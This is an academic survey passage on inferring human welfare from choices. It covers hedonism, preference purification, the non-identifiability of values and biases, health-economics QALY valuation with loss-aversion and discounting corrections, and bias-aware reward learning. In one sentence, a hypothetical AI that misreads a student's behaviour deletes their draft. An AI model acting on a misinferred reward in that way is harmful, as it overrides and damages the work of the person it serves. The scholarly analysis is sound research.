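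*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasoning should also have led him to happiness. He discounts preferences that arise from ignorance, but people's preferences can look irrational for other reasons, such as caring too little about their future welfare or pursuing biological success at the expense of happiness. According to the paper, if we keep correcting for such failings, we are left with happiness.

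Harsanyi thinks people want real love and success, not just pleasant experiences, and would not settle for an illusion even if they could never tell the difference. He also argues that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly to help them, rather than for the pleasure of helping. The point about illusions is a serious objection to hedonism. The other is weaker, because a hedonist can agree that parents act for their children's sake and add that the sacrifice leaves the parents worse off.

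It is also unclear how to combine different feelings into one number. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, imagine a man called Norman whose only relevant feelings are hunger, at 3, and fatigue, at 6, where higher numbers are better. If he rates his happiness at 4, he has given hunger twice as much weight as fatigue. If he rates his satisfaction at 5, he has given fatigue twice as much weight as hunger. The weights then depend on which word the survey uses, and there is no particular reason to prefer either word.

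### Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

Correcting people's preferences assumes that a definite preference will remain once the errors are gone. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then named a price at which they would sell it. The median value was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, so at least one of these values is mistaken. But the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

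In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungry. The time of asking shouldn't matter, but the fact that it did doesn't tell us whether an apple or a Mars bar was the right choice.

Infante and colleagues argue that economists who try to purify preferences implicitly picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists explain the shell in detail but don't explain how the agent inside thinks or where its preferences come from. Perhaps a person has no preference between an apple and a Mars bar unless something steers their attention.

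They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest supplier because the tariffs are complicated. Here we can rank the options by price without knowing anything about the customer's judgement. We can rank a few pairs of lives without knowing about the person's judgement too, for example if the lives are identical except that one includes an extra month of pointless agony, but we can rarely do this for the comparisons that people find difficult.

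*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which is how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which is whether their attitudes fit together. On this view, purified preferences are a coherent version of a person's existing preferences, so we need not imagine an inner reasoner. This answers the psychological objection but not the problem of the mug, because someone who always values the mug at $3.12 is coherent, and so is someone who always values it at $7.12.

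Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences should not be treated as basic. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate these standards. An assistant that advises on careers might then have a duty to explain what each career is like, even if its users would rather hear that they have already chosen well.

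*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that such standards can themselves conflict, with no common scale for comparing them. Honesty and kindness might conflict in this way when someone asks whether they have wasted their life. The paper also points out that behaviour rarely shows why a choice is hard. If someone picks law over music half the time, the two careers may be equally good for her, she may be unsure which is better, or their merits may be impossible to compare. A Bradley–Terry model would give both careers the same score in all three cases. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) instead models a person's priorities separately and lets them conflict.

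A designer who learns people's values instead of their preferences still has to recognise mistakes, because someone who values friendship above everything may be wrong about which career would leave more time for it.

### Value plus bias

Suppose we have settled on a standard, so that each life has a true value V. When people judge a life, they add a bias b, which may be positive or negative. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

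log(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = β[(V(A) + b(A)) − (V(B) + b(B))]

Only the sum V + b appears in the formula, so we can add any amount to a life's value, subtract the same amount from its bias, and leave every predicted choice unchanged. A shared dislike of weak endings could therefore put the wrong life first without worsening the fit.

Two models can fit the answers equally well yet rank all the lives in exactly opposite orders. If V is each life's value in the first model, we can build the second by subtracting 2V from that value and adding 2V to the life's bias, so that its value becomes −V.

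*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that more data of the same kind cannot help. Suppose Life A is better in one possible world and Life B is better in another, but people give the same answers in both. Any procedure that uses only those answers must pick A with the same probability, p, in both worlds. It is right with probability p in the first world and at most 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them it does no better than a coin toss.

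### Why simplicity does not help

The formula above assumes a particular model of choice, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

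Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even so, every possible reward function fits that behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the same behaviour. An earlier theorem implies that, whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function that fits and under which the system's shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

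Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. It would be natural to do the same here, since a planner that ignores what the person wants seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this does not solve the problem:

1. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
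2. Several absurd explanations add only a few instructions to that program, which makes them about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Any sensible explanation has an opposite in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse. Adding two minus signs produces it, so the two are about equally simple.

The table applies this to someone who chooses Life A over Life B:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
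|---|---|
| Nothing | By a fixed habit that happens to favour A |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | As badly as possible |
| A long and pleasant life | Well, except that endings count for too much |
| A short and unpleasant life | Against their own wishes, with the same quirk about endings |

The top three rows give the absurd explanations, which are among the simplest. Most people would find the explanation in the fourth row the most sensible, and the last row gives its opposite.

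The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the sensible explanation. The proof assumes a language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the absurd ones, and they argue for this but don't prove it. A sensible explanation has to account for the size of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to determine whether people want something or its opposite.

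People nevertheless work out each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The task may therefore still be possible despite the theorem, but the designer has to supply some such assumption.

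### Trusting what people say about their lives

One suggestion is for an AI system to first ask people what kind of life they want to lead while they work out their values. They might ask for safety, time to think, good company and no pressure from the AI. The system would then learn their full values only from the people they became by living that way.

The theorem still applies to this suggestion, because saying how you want your life to go is also behaviour. The suggestion works by adding the assumption that people, though they may be wrong about many things, are not wrong about how they want their lives to go. But they may well be, as when someone insists that no AI should try to change their mind but would have been better off hearing its arguments.

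Evidence on how people judge whole lives gives further reason for doubt. In Mogilner and Norton's survey, many people would choose experienced happiness for their whole life but not for the next hour. Trusting what people say about whole lives means accepting the first answer over the second. People's own health also strongly affected which life they chose.

The assumption is more plausible for the early questions than for the later ones. People probably know that they think better when they feel safe and unhurried, even if they can't say whether a long life with a dull end beats a shorter one. But the conditions they ask for will also shape what they come to value. Someone who reflects for ten years in a monastery may end up with different values from someone who spends those years in a large family, and we would still need to decide whose conclusions to trust.

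### What consistency tests can find

Asking people the same question more than once can at least reveal some bad answers. Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types and suggest treating each type differently. The scores below are out of 100, and each set came from one person who rated the same exchange more than once.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
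|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the process, such as careless reading | A reply that just repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the question or screen the raters |
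| Genuine preference | A real opinion, though perhaps an unsettled one | An AI's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good scored 63 and 85 | Train on it and allow for disagreement |

To tell these apart, a researcher can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the options, or ask related questions. In one dataset, people rated the harmfulness of requests that meant the same thing but used different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues could not use people's background, politics or psychology to predict who would be inconsistent, so a designer can't use those traits to recruit more reliable people. Leaving out the inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm.

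People with stable preferences can still give inconsistent answers. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) points out that choices and valuations can differ simply because one is noisier than the other. If someone thinks Life A is better by 1, they favour it 73% of the time when β = 1, but only 56% of the time when their answers are noisier and β = 0.25. Noise of this kind can't push one figure above 50% and the other below it, so a majority that changes sides between choices and valuations is stronger evidence of a real inconsistency.

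A stable bias passes all of these tests. Someone who always marks down lives with weak endings will do so whenever we ask, whichever life comes first and however we word the descriptions. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise a similar limit. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly reliable while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant. Similarly, a person might consistently read "the better life" as "the more admirable life".

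Changing the form of the question can reveal more. The person who preferred Life A to Life B but would accept five more years has given conflicting answers, although she might pass every test that uses only one of the two questions. As with the coffee mug, we know that at least one answer is wrong, but we still need a standard to decide which.

### When choosing changes what is chosen

All of this assumes that a life is worth the same to someone whether they choose it or someone else chooses it for them. Bernheim and colleagues show that this can be false. They describe a woman, Norma, who must divide money between herself and a friend. She would love to receive all of it, but can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always divides it equally.

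Suppose that having all the money is worth 10 to Norma and having half is worth 5, but that the guilt of taking it all herself would lower the 10 by 8 (the numbers are invented). Taking everything would leave her with 2, so she doesn't make a mistake when she shares. If someone else gave her everything, she would get the full 10, so anyone choosing on her behalf would make a mistake by copying her choice.

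Asking whether she would like someone else to decide doesn't help, because if she knew that this person would give her everything, she would feel just as responsible for handing over the decision. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding further layers of choice, such as choices about which options to have, never solves the problem. Whatever value we assume each outcome has in itself, some set of feelings about choosing will explain all the same choices.

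The researchers tested this with 2,740 people online. In some rounds, people chose between a more equal split of money, such as $2 each, and a less equal one, such as $4 for themselves and nothing for their partner. In others, a computer picked the split. People rated seven feelings about each result, including guilt, pride and happiness. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, then converted the differences into dollars.

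On average, people valued the same split more when the computer picked it, by $1.03 for less equal splits and $0.37 for more equal ones. People's own choices therefore made equal splits look better for them than those splits would be if someone else decided. When people could see which option the computer had rejected, the gap was still $0.76 for less equal splits, but for more equal ones it was too small to distinguish from chance.

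The sums were small, but larger decisions can involve the same feelings. A woman might turn down a job abroad because she would feel guilty about leaving her sick father, yet she might have been happier there than at home if her employer had posted her without asking. A system that learned from her choice would infer that staying was better for her, which would be wrong if the system were making the decision. People may also value a career partly because they picked it, and so be less happy if the same career were assigned to them. People's choices only lead to outcomes they picked themselves, so those choices can't show how they would feel if a system decided for them.

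### What could break the tie

To separate value from bias, a designer needs an assumption or another kind of data, and some methods for training reward models already use one or both. One approach is to vary something that shouldn't matter while keeping the options the same. In Mogilner and Norton's holiday study, 60% of students who saw a calendar of the whole year chose happiness at the time, compared with 77% of those who saw a single month. In log-odds, these shares are 0.41 and 1.21. The holiday was the same, so the calendars' biases must differ by 0.80, ignoring random error. We still don't know which calendar misled people, or whether both did. The true difference in value between the options is 0.41 if the year calendar was neutral, and 1.21 if the month calendar was.

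A designer could also include questions with known answers, like the choice between energy tariffs. For a hedonist, the cold-water experiment is one of these, since the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. The share of people who chose the longer trial indicates how strong the bias is, and the designer could use this to correct for it in other choices. This assumes that the bias is equally strong in those choices, and the chocolate and wine example suggests it may not be.

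Reports of how people feel can also help separate value from bias, but only if they don't contain the same bias as the choices. Bernheim and colleagues use reports to find out what each option feels like and choices to work out how much each feeling matters. Their method assumes that only people's states of mind affect their welfare. Students rated a scientist's life as much less good when his famous drug was discovered, after his death, to cause birth defects. The method would ignore this discovery because it came too late to affect his state of mind.

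Finally, researchers can intervene and see how people's answers change. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that observation alone can't show whether people act as they do because of their circumstances or because they misread the evidence, and calls for randomised controls and carefully calibrated interventions. It warns that identifying a bias is not the same as correcting it or making anyone better off, and that people may also respond to an intervention out of tiredness, annoyance or distrust. In the survey by Adler and colleagues, reading about how well people adapt to illness made some participants more willing to choose a happy life in poor health. They may have learned something about illness, or they may have given the answer that the text seemed to favour.

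## Choices between lives in health economics, and how they are corrected

For decades, health economists have fitted value functions to people's choices between lives, and some have also tried to measure and remove the biases in those choices. They want a number for each state of health, so that a health service can compare a treatment that lengthens life with one that relieves pain. This number is the weight in a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and most other years fall in between.

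### Three ways to ask

Many of these surveys describe health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. With five levels of severity for each, it can describe 3,125 health states.

In the time trade-off, which the operations researcher George Torrance and colleagues developed, a person imagines living for 10 years in one of these states and then dying. An interviewer offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the person finds the two lives equally good. If this happens at 7 years, the weight w of the state must satisfy

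10 × w = 7 × 1

so w = 0.7. Someone who would rather die at once than live in the state gets a different question, with 10 healthy years added before the 10 bad ones. If they find this 20-year life only as good as 5 healthy years, the state has a weight of (5 − 10)/10 = −0.5.

*Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) combined time trade-offs with simple paired choices from 996 people in England. The resulting weights ranged from 0.95, for slight problems with only walking or only usual activities, to −0.285, for extreme problems of all five kinds.

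*A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* explains that the standard gamble comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk. The person chooses between staying in a health state for certain and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them immediately. In an example from *The Corrective Approach* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019), someone who would accept up to a 10% risk of death to get rid of moderate back pain gives that state a weight of 0.9.

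The two methods should give the same weight, but the standard gamble usually gives a higher one. *A comparison of individual and collective decision making for standard gamble* found that the gap was larger for more severe states, and that neither practice nor deciding as a group reduced it.

The third method is closest to preference-based reinforcement learning. People choose between two lives that differ in both health and length. Bansback, Hole and colleagues (2014), in *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, put 15 such pairs to each of 1,799 people in the UK, with lives lasting 1, 5 or 10 years. Leaving out a constant that should be zero, their model scores a life as

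score = h × years − d × years

where h is the value of a healthy year and d is how much the health problems take off each year. Adding a Gumbel error to each score gives a logit model of the same form as Bradley–Terry. The weight of a state is then 1 − d/h. If h is 0.5 and d is 0.15, for example, the weight is 0.7. Ten years in this state and seven healthy years both score 3.5, so the model predicts an even split. If the healthy life lasts eight years instead, 62% should choose it.

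Dividing d by h removes the arbitrary scale of the fitted scores. Including lives of different lengths also fixes the zero point, which comparisons between equally long lives do not determine. But this works only if people value time as the model assumes.

### Testing the sum

QALYs are additive. Four years at a weight of 0.7 and six years at a weight of 1 make 8.8 QALYs in either order, and a health state has the same weight in its first month as in its tenth year.

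Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australians about their reasoning as they made such choices. Almost half showed a pattern called maximal endurable time, preferring a very poor state to immediate death but a short time in that state to a long one. The point at which more time became worse ranged from three months to two years. No constant weight on time in the state can produce this pattern, because a positive weight makes more time better and a negative one makes immediate death best.

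Some of this may have little to do with the health state itself. Most participants wanted a few final weeks to say goodbye, put their affairs in order or pass on their computer passwords. A month in severe pain might be worth having for these reasons, although a second month would add much less.

Other participants did not combine health with time in the way the model requires. When both lives included the same health problem but one life was longer, some ignored the problem, and one "just put a line through it". Suppose one life lasts four years and the other eight, and both include pain that lowers the value of each year by 0.2 QALYs. The pain removes 0.8 QALYs from the shorter life and 1.6 from the longer one, so ignoring it exaggerates the longer life's advantage. The fitted model would then underestimate how bad the pain is. Coloured shading, which researchers use to make the task easier,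 encouraged this shortcut.

Twenty-one interviews can't show how common these habits are, but Peasgood and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of two larger surveys in which most respondents seemed to treat health and length as separate considerations. Even careful participants could be inconsistent. One chose a long time in a terrible state over immediate death when thinking of family. The same participant then preferred immediate death to six months in a less severe state when thinking of how quick a heart attack would be.

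### Discounting and immediate death

People may also give less weight to later years. The values of the years can still be added up, but ten years are then worth less than ten times as much as one. Pullenayegum, Jonker and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate Death*, analysed how 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago chose between lives lasting from six months to 15 years, and estimated a discount rate of 23%. At that rate, the tenth year is worth about 12% as much as the first.

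A time trade-off undervalues a health state if the person discounts the future. Someone who accepts 7 healthy years in place of 10 ill ones gives up the last three years, which matter least to them. At a discount rate of 23% a year, 7 healthy years are worth 89% as much as 10 healthy years, so the weight on the ill years should be 0.89 instead of 0.7.

It is less clear that people simply prefer to have good things sooner. Some of the Australians gave distant years less weight because they expected to be old and ill by then, even though the question specified what their health would be. Others saw hardly any difference between 15 and 18 years. A fitted discount rate could reflect any of these three things.

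In a QALY calculation, immediate death should be worth zero, the same as a life of no length. But when the model treats all years equally, the choices in Trinidad and Tobago implied a value of −2.1, or about two healthy years worse than a life of no length. Allowing for discounting raised the value only to −0.28.

Researchers therefore have to decide which of the two to call zero. The table shows how this changes the weight of the worst state, with extreme problems of all five kinds:

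| How the model treats time | Zero is a life of no length | Zero is immediate death |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | −1.03 | 0.34 |
| Later years count for less | −0.54 | −0.21 |

So the same answers can make this state seem either much worse than being dead or about a third as good as full health. Pullenayegum and colleagues recommend allowing for discounting and setting zero at a life of no length, partly because −0.54 is close to the −0.61 from a time trade-off survey in the same country. But that survey also relied on stated choices, and the usual time trade-off calculation ignores discounting. The match is useful for replacing expensive interviews with an online survey, but weaker evidence that either figure measures welfare.

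### Telling people how satisfied they would be

The EQ-5D describes a person's problems but not their satisfaction with life. In *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013), 645 people in the UK chose between five years in a poor state and three years in full health. Choosing the three healthy years implies a weight below 0.6 for the poor state. Some descriptions added that the person was highly satisfied or dissatisfied with their life or health, or had "learnt to live" with the condition.

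When the condition was extreme pain, describing the person as highly satisfied with life reduced the chance that respondents chose the shorter, healthy life by about 32 percentage points. Saying that the person had learnt to live with the pain had about the same effect. When the condition was being unable to walk, high life satisfaction reduced that chance by 14 points, and having learnt to live with the condition made no clear difference. Respondents probably already assumed that they would get used to not walking, but not to pain.

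Dolan and colleagues suggest that the extra information makes preferences better informed, but that is true only if people in the health state are as satisfied as respondents are told. According to research they cite, people adapt to some disabilities and heart problems but not to mental illness, so describing a severely depressed person as satisfied could mislead respondents. The results do show that respondents given only a short list of symptoms have to guess how satisfied people in that state are, and that this matters a great deal to their choice.

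### Patients and the public

Patients have less need to guess what living with a health problem is like. In the same survey, respondents who already had problems with pain or depression were more likely to choose the longer life with extreme pain or extreme depression. This fits the pattern Adler and colleagues found. These respondents may have learned that they can cope, or they may think the extreme version can't be much worse than what they have. But experience of one problem doesn't always make people more tolerant of another. Respondents who were unable to walk tended to prefer the shorter, healthy life to the longer one in extreme pain.

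Dolan and colleagues report that mobility affects people's choices much more than it affects their life satisfaction, which depends most on mental health. A health service that relied on such choices might spend too little on treating depression. In the more recent English survey by Devlin and colleagues, respondents gave most weight to pain and to anxiety or depression, so the mismatch may have shrunk.

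NICE, which assesses whether treatments offer the English health service value for money, requires health-state values to come from the general public. Devlin and colleagues attribute this to the belief that the public's views should count because the public pays for health care and may need it. This argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't show that the public judges illness accurately. *Whom should we ask?* reviews 82 articles that argue for using either the public's values or patients' values. One group of arguments for using patients' values is that the public fails to value health states properly.

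Patients' answers have their own problems. Dolan and colleagues point out that someone who has been ill for years may imagine *becoming* healthy instead of *being* healthy. The relief of recovery would then make full health look better and their own state look worse. Another option is to inform the public better. In one study that Dolan and colleagues cite, members of the public listened to recordings of patients explaining how they had got used to their condition, and then valued that condition more highly.

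### Removing loss aversion step by step

The gap between the time trade-off and the standard gamble suggests that at least one of them is biased. One explanation comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

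If people take the 10 years of illness as their reference point, giving up years feels like a loss, so they give up too few and the weight comes out too high. In the standard gamble, the possible loss is death, and people also exaggerate its small probability, which pushes the weight up further.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured these effects in each person separately and then removed them. They used answers from 97 students in Rotterdam and proceeded as follows:

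1. **Raw weights.** The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and valued three states by both methods.
2. **Loss aversion.** The students considered gambles that would lengthen or shorten their lives. Suppose someone is indifferent between no change and an even chance of gaining 5 years or losing 3. They find an even chance of gaining 5 years or nothing as good as 2 extra years for certain, and an even chance of losing 3 years or nothing as bad as losing 1 for certain. Losing one year therefore matters to them as much as gaining two, and their loss aversion, λ, is 2.
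3. **Value of life duration.** Further gambles identified a series of gains and losses that were equally far apart in value. For the typical student, each further year gained added less than the one before, and each further year lost hurt less.
4. **Probability weighting.** The students said how many certain years were as good as gambles with chances from 10% to 90%.
5. **Correction.** The researchers put each student's results into a formula for the weight that would explain the original answer.

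If all years count equally, the formula for the time trade-off is easy to derive. Moving from 10 years of illness to 7 healthy ones means losing three years worth w each and improving the other seven by 1 − w each. The person is indifferent when

7 × (1 − w) = λ × 3 × w

Without loss aversion (λ = 1), this gives 0.7 as before. With λ = 2, it gives 0.54.

For the standard gamble, the equation is

a × (1 − w) = λ × b × w

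where a is the weight the person puts on the chance of a cure and b the weight on the chance of death. Someone who accepts a 10% risk of death has a raw weight of 0.9. Allowing for a λ of 2 lowers this to 0.82. If the person also treats the 10% risk as if it were about 13% and the 90% chance as if it were 88%, which is typical of these students, the weight falls to 0.77.

The students' median λ was 2, and 72% of them were loss averse. These are the average weights before and after the full correction:

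| State | Time trade-off, before | Standard gamble, before | Time trade-off, after | Standard gamble, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Most severe | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Before the correction, the methods differed clearly for all three states. Afterwards, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

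Such changes could affect which treatments a health service pays for. In *The Corrective Approach*, Lipman and colleagues imagine a treatment that costs €20,000 a year and gives patients in the middle state 30 years of full health. It costs about €51,000 per QALY with the raw time trade-off weight and €68,000 with the raw standard gamble weight. The corrected weights lower this to €36,000 or €37,000.

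### Does agreement show that the weights are right?

Two methods can agree and still be wrong, as they would if every answer were replaced with 0.5. Lipman and colleagues recognise that their correction may have a milder form of this problem, bringing the methods closer by squeezing all the weights together. Their figures suggest that this is not the main explanation, because the distance between the mildest and the most severe state shrank by about a fifth, while the gap between the methods shrank by about 70% to 86%.

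The corrected weights are implausibly low, however. The mildest state, slight problems with walking and usual activities, has a corrected weight of 0.49, which implies that two years with these problems are worth less than one year in full health. The official Dutch value for this state is 0.876. Students gave lower values than the general population even before the correction, but that accounts for only part of the difference.

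The agreement also depended on using each student's measured points for probability weighting and the value of time. When the researchers fitted standard curves instead, clear gaps between the methods remained. Both formulas also assume that people use the years of illness as their reference point. The formulas don't apply if people compare everything with full health instead.

Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023), in *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, tested the correction more directly. They explained QALYs to 66 German students, showed them their own raw and corrected weights, and asked which better reflected their views. For each of three states, more students chose the raw weight, although the majority was clear only for the mildest. The students also placed each state directly on a scale from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health):

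| State | Raw weight | Corrected weight | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Most severe | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

All three direct ratings are below the raw weights but closer to them than to the corrected weights, so the correction seems to go in the right direction but too far. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, extended the method to states worse than being dead in a study of 150 members of the public. According to Richelshagen and colleagues, people in that study who reconsidered their answers also tended to change them in the direction of the correction.

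A direct rating comes from the same person, so it can't reveal an error that also affects how they imagine illness. Richelshagen and colleagues also simplified the correction by assuming that everyone values length of life in the same way. Even so, designers should worry about a correction if most people reject the result as a description of their own preferences. In any case, removing loss aversion could be a mistake if it expresses something people care about, and Lipman and colleagues decline to call it irrational.

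### When the correction adds noise

Adults are more reluctant to trade away years of life for a child than for themselves, so they value the same health states more highly when imagining a 10-year-old. Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, tested whether loss aversion explains this difference. They measured the loss aversion of 100 UK adults from both perspectives and corrected the adults' answers for it.

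The gap remained after the correction. For one state, the average weight fell from 0.46 to 0.03 for oneself and from 0.59 to 0.34 for a child. The weights also became far more spread out, especially for states worse than being dead, where the formula multiplies the negative weight by λ.

Some people refused almost any gamble with years of life, which gave them a λ as high as 25. For someone indifferent between 10 ill years and 7 healthy ones, a λ of 25 would cut the weight on an ill year from 0.7 to 0.09. Hoogenboom and Lipman therefore capped λ at 5, which would give a weight of 0.32. But refusing to gamble may reflect a dislike of gambling with life more than a dislike of losing years. If so, the correction would adjust for a bias that isn't present in the time trade-off, which involves no gamble.

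Researchers can correct for discounting without using gambles. They ask when a person would rather have their healthy years, and work out how much of the total value falls in each part of a long period. In an example from *The effect of duration and time preference on the gap*, someone finds 20 years in a poor state as good as 7 healthy ones, which gives a raw weight of 7/20, or 0.35. Their other answers show that the first 7 years hold 28.1% of the value of the whole period and the first 20 years hold 71.4%, so the corrected weight is 0.281/0.714, or 0.39. Hoogenboom and Lipman report that a correction for discounting did remove the gap between adults and children in another study.

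### Imagining the future vividly

Preventing the bias would be simpler than correcting it. In earlier experiments, people who vividly imagined their own future became more willing to wait for larger rewards. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, tried this with 150 UK adults. Before the time trade-offs, one group imagined living with moderate problems of all five kinds 10 and 20 years ahead, and described where they would be, who they would be with and how they would feel. The other group described recent events, such as their last meal.

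Imagining the future had no clear effect. Of those who imagined the future, 83% valued later years less than earlier ones, compared with 82% of the others. The average strength of discounting was the same in both groups. The weights were 0.05 higher in the group that imagined the future, but this could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a difference of 0.07, which researchers consider large enough to matter.

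The exercise may have been the problem, because Lang and colleagues asked people to picture themselves in poor health. They point out that imagining the future reduces discounting mainly when the imagined events are pleasant.

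## Correcting human feedback for bias in reward learning

Choices alone don't show how much they reflect people's values and how much they reflect bias, so every correction has to add an assumption or another kind of data. Researchers have tried to correct for bias by changing the formula that links scores to choices, the weight given to each answer, the question people are asked, and when they answer it.

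### Writing the bias into the choice model

The Bradley–Terry model treats every departure from the best choice as random error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a model in which people may also have false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and one-day steps, $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 feels like $100 and the $110 feels like $55, so they take the $100.

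In the examples, people walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has the same tastes but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The program computes the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the route.

In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop on two trips and at the cafe on one. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers doughnuts. A model with it put the probability that they prefer the cafe at 59%, and 54% of 50 people who saw the same trips agreed that they prefer the cafe. The margin of error is 7 points, so 54% is hardly different from an even split. Other people's guesses are also a weak standard for judging a correction, since the guessers may share a mistake. Evans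 and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

The same method could correct the comparison between lives A and B. If a dislike of B's weaker ending takes 1.5 off its score, as in the earlier example, a designer can write this into the formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B) + 1.5)))

When 62% of people choose A, this model puts B ahead by 1 instead of behind by 0.5, which is correct in that example. But the designer needs a way to estimate the 1.5 correction. One way is to ask people to compare B with a life that has the same five weaker years in the middle. If additivity holds, the two lives are equally good, so any preference between them measures the bias, though Velleman would say it measures part of the lives' value.

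A bias can be useful if the designer models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are, so the designer learns nothing about them, but an over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward and so reveals which it is. However, they found that treating a biased person as merely noisy did much more damage than the bias itself.

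### Learning the bias from tasks with known rewards

Assuming the wrong bias can lead to odd conclusions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. A program that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and might delete the draft so the student can write it again.

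Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if the bias can take any form, so they assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks and that the designer already knows what people want in some of those tasks. They first trained a neural network on the tasks with known rewards to learn how a person turns wants into actions. They then held the network fixed and looked for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour in the other tasks.

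They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated person moving around 14 × 14 grids, with 7,000 examples where the reward was known and 1,000 where the program had to infer it. "Naive" people discount hyperbolically without foreseeing it, like Alice, and "overconfident" people underestimate the chance of slipping off course. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system obtained by acting on the inferred rewards:

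| Simulated person | Bias learned from known rewards | Network that assumes noisy rationality | Exact planner that assumes near-perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 87% | 74% | 98% |
| Naive | 91% | 74% | 96% |
| Naive, with random errors | 99% | 77% | 48% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 79% | 84% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 | 90% | 80% | 72% |

Learning the bias helped on average, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. When people made no random errors, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of them usually did better.

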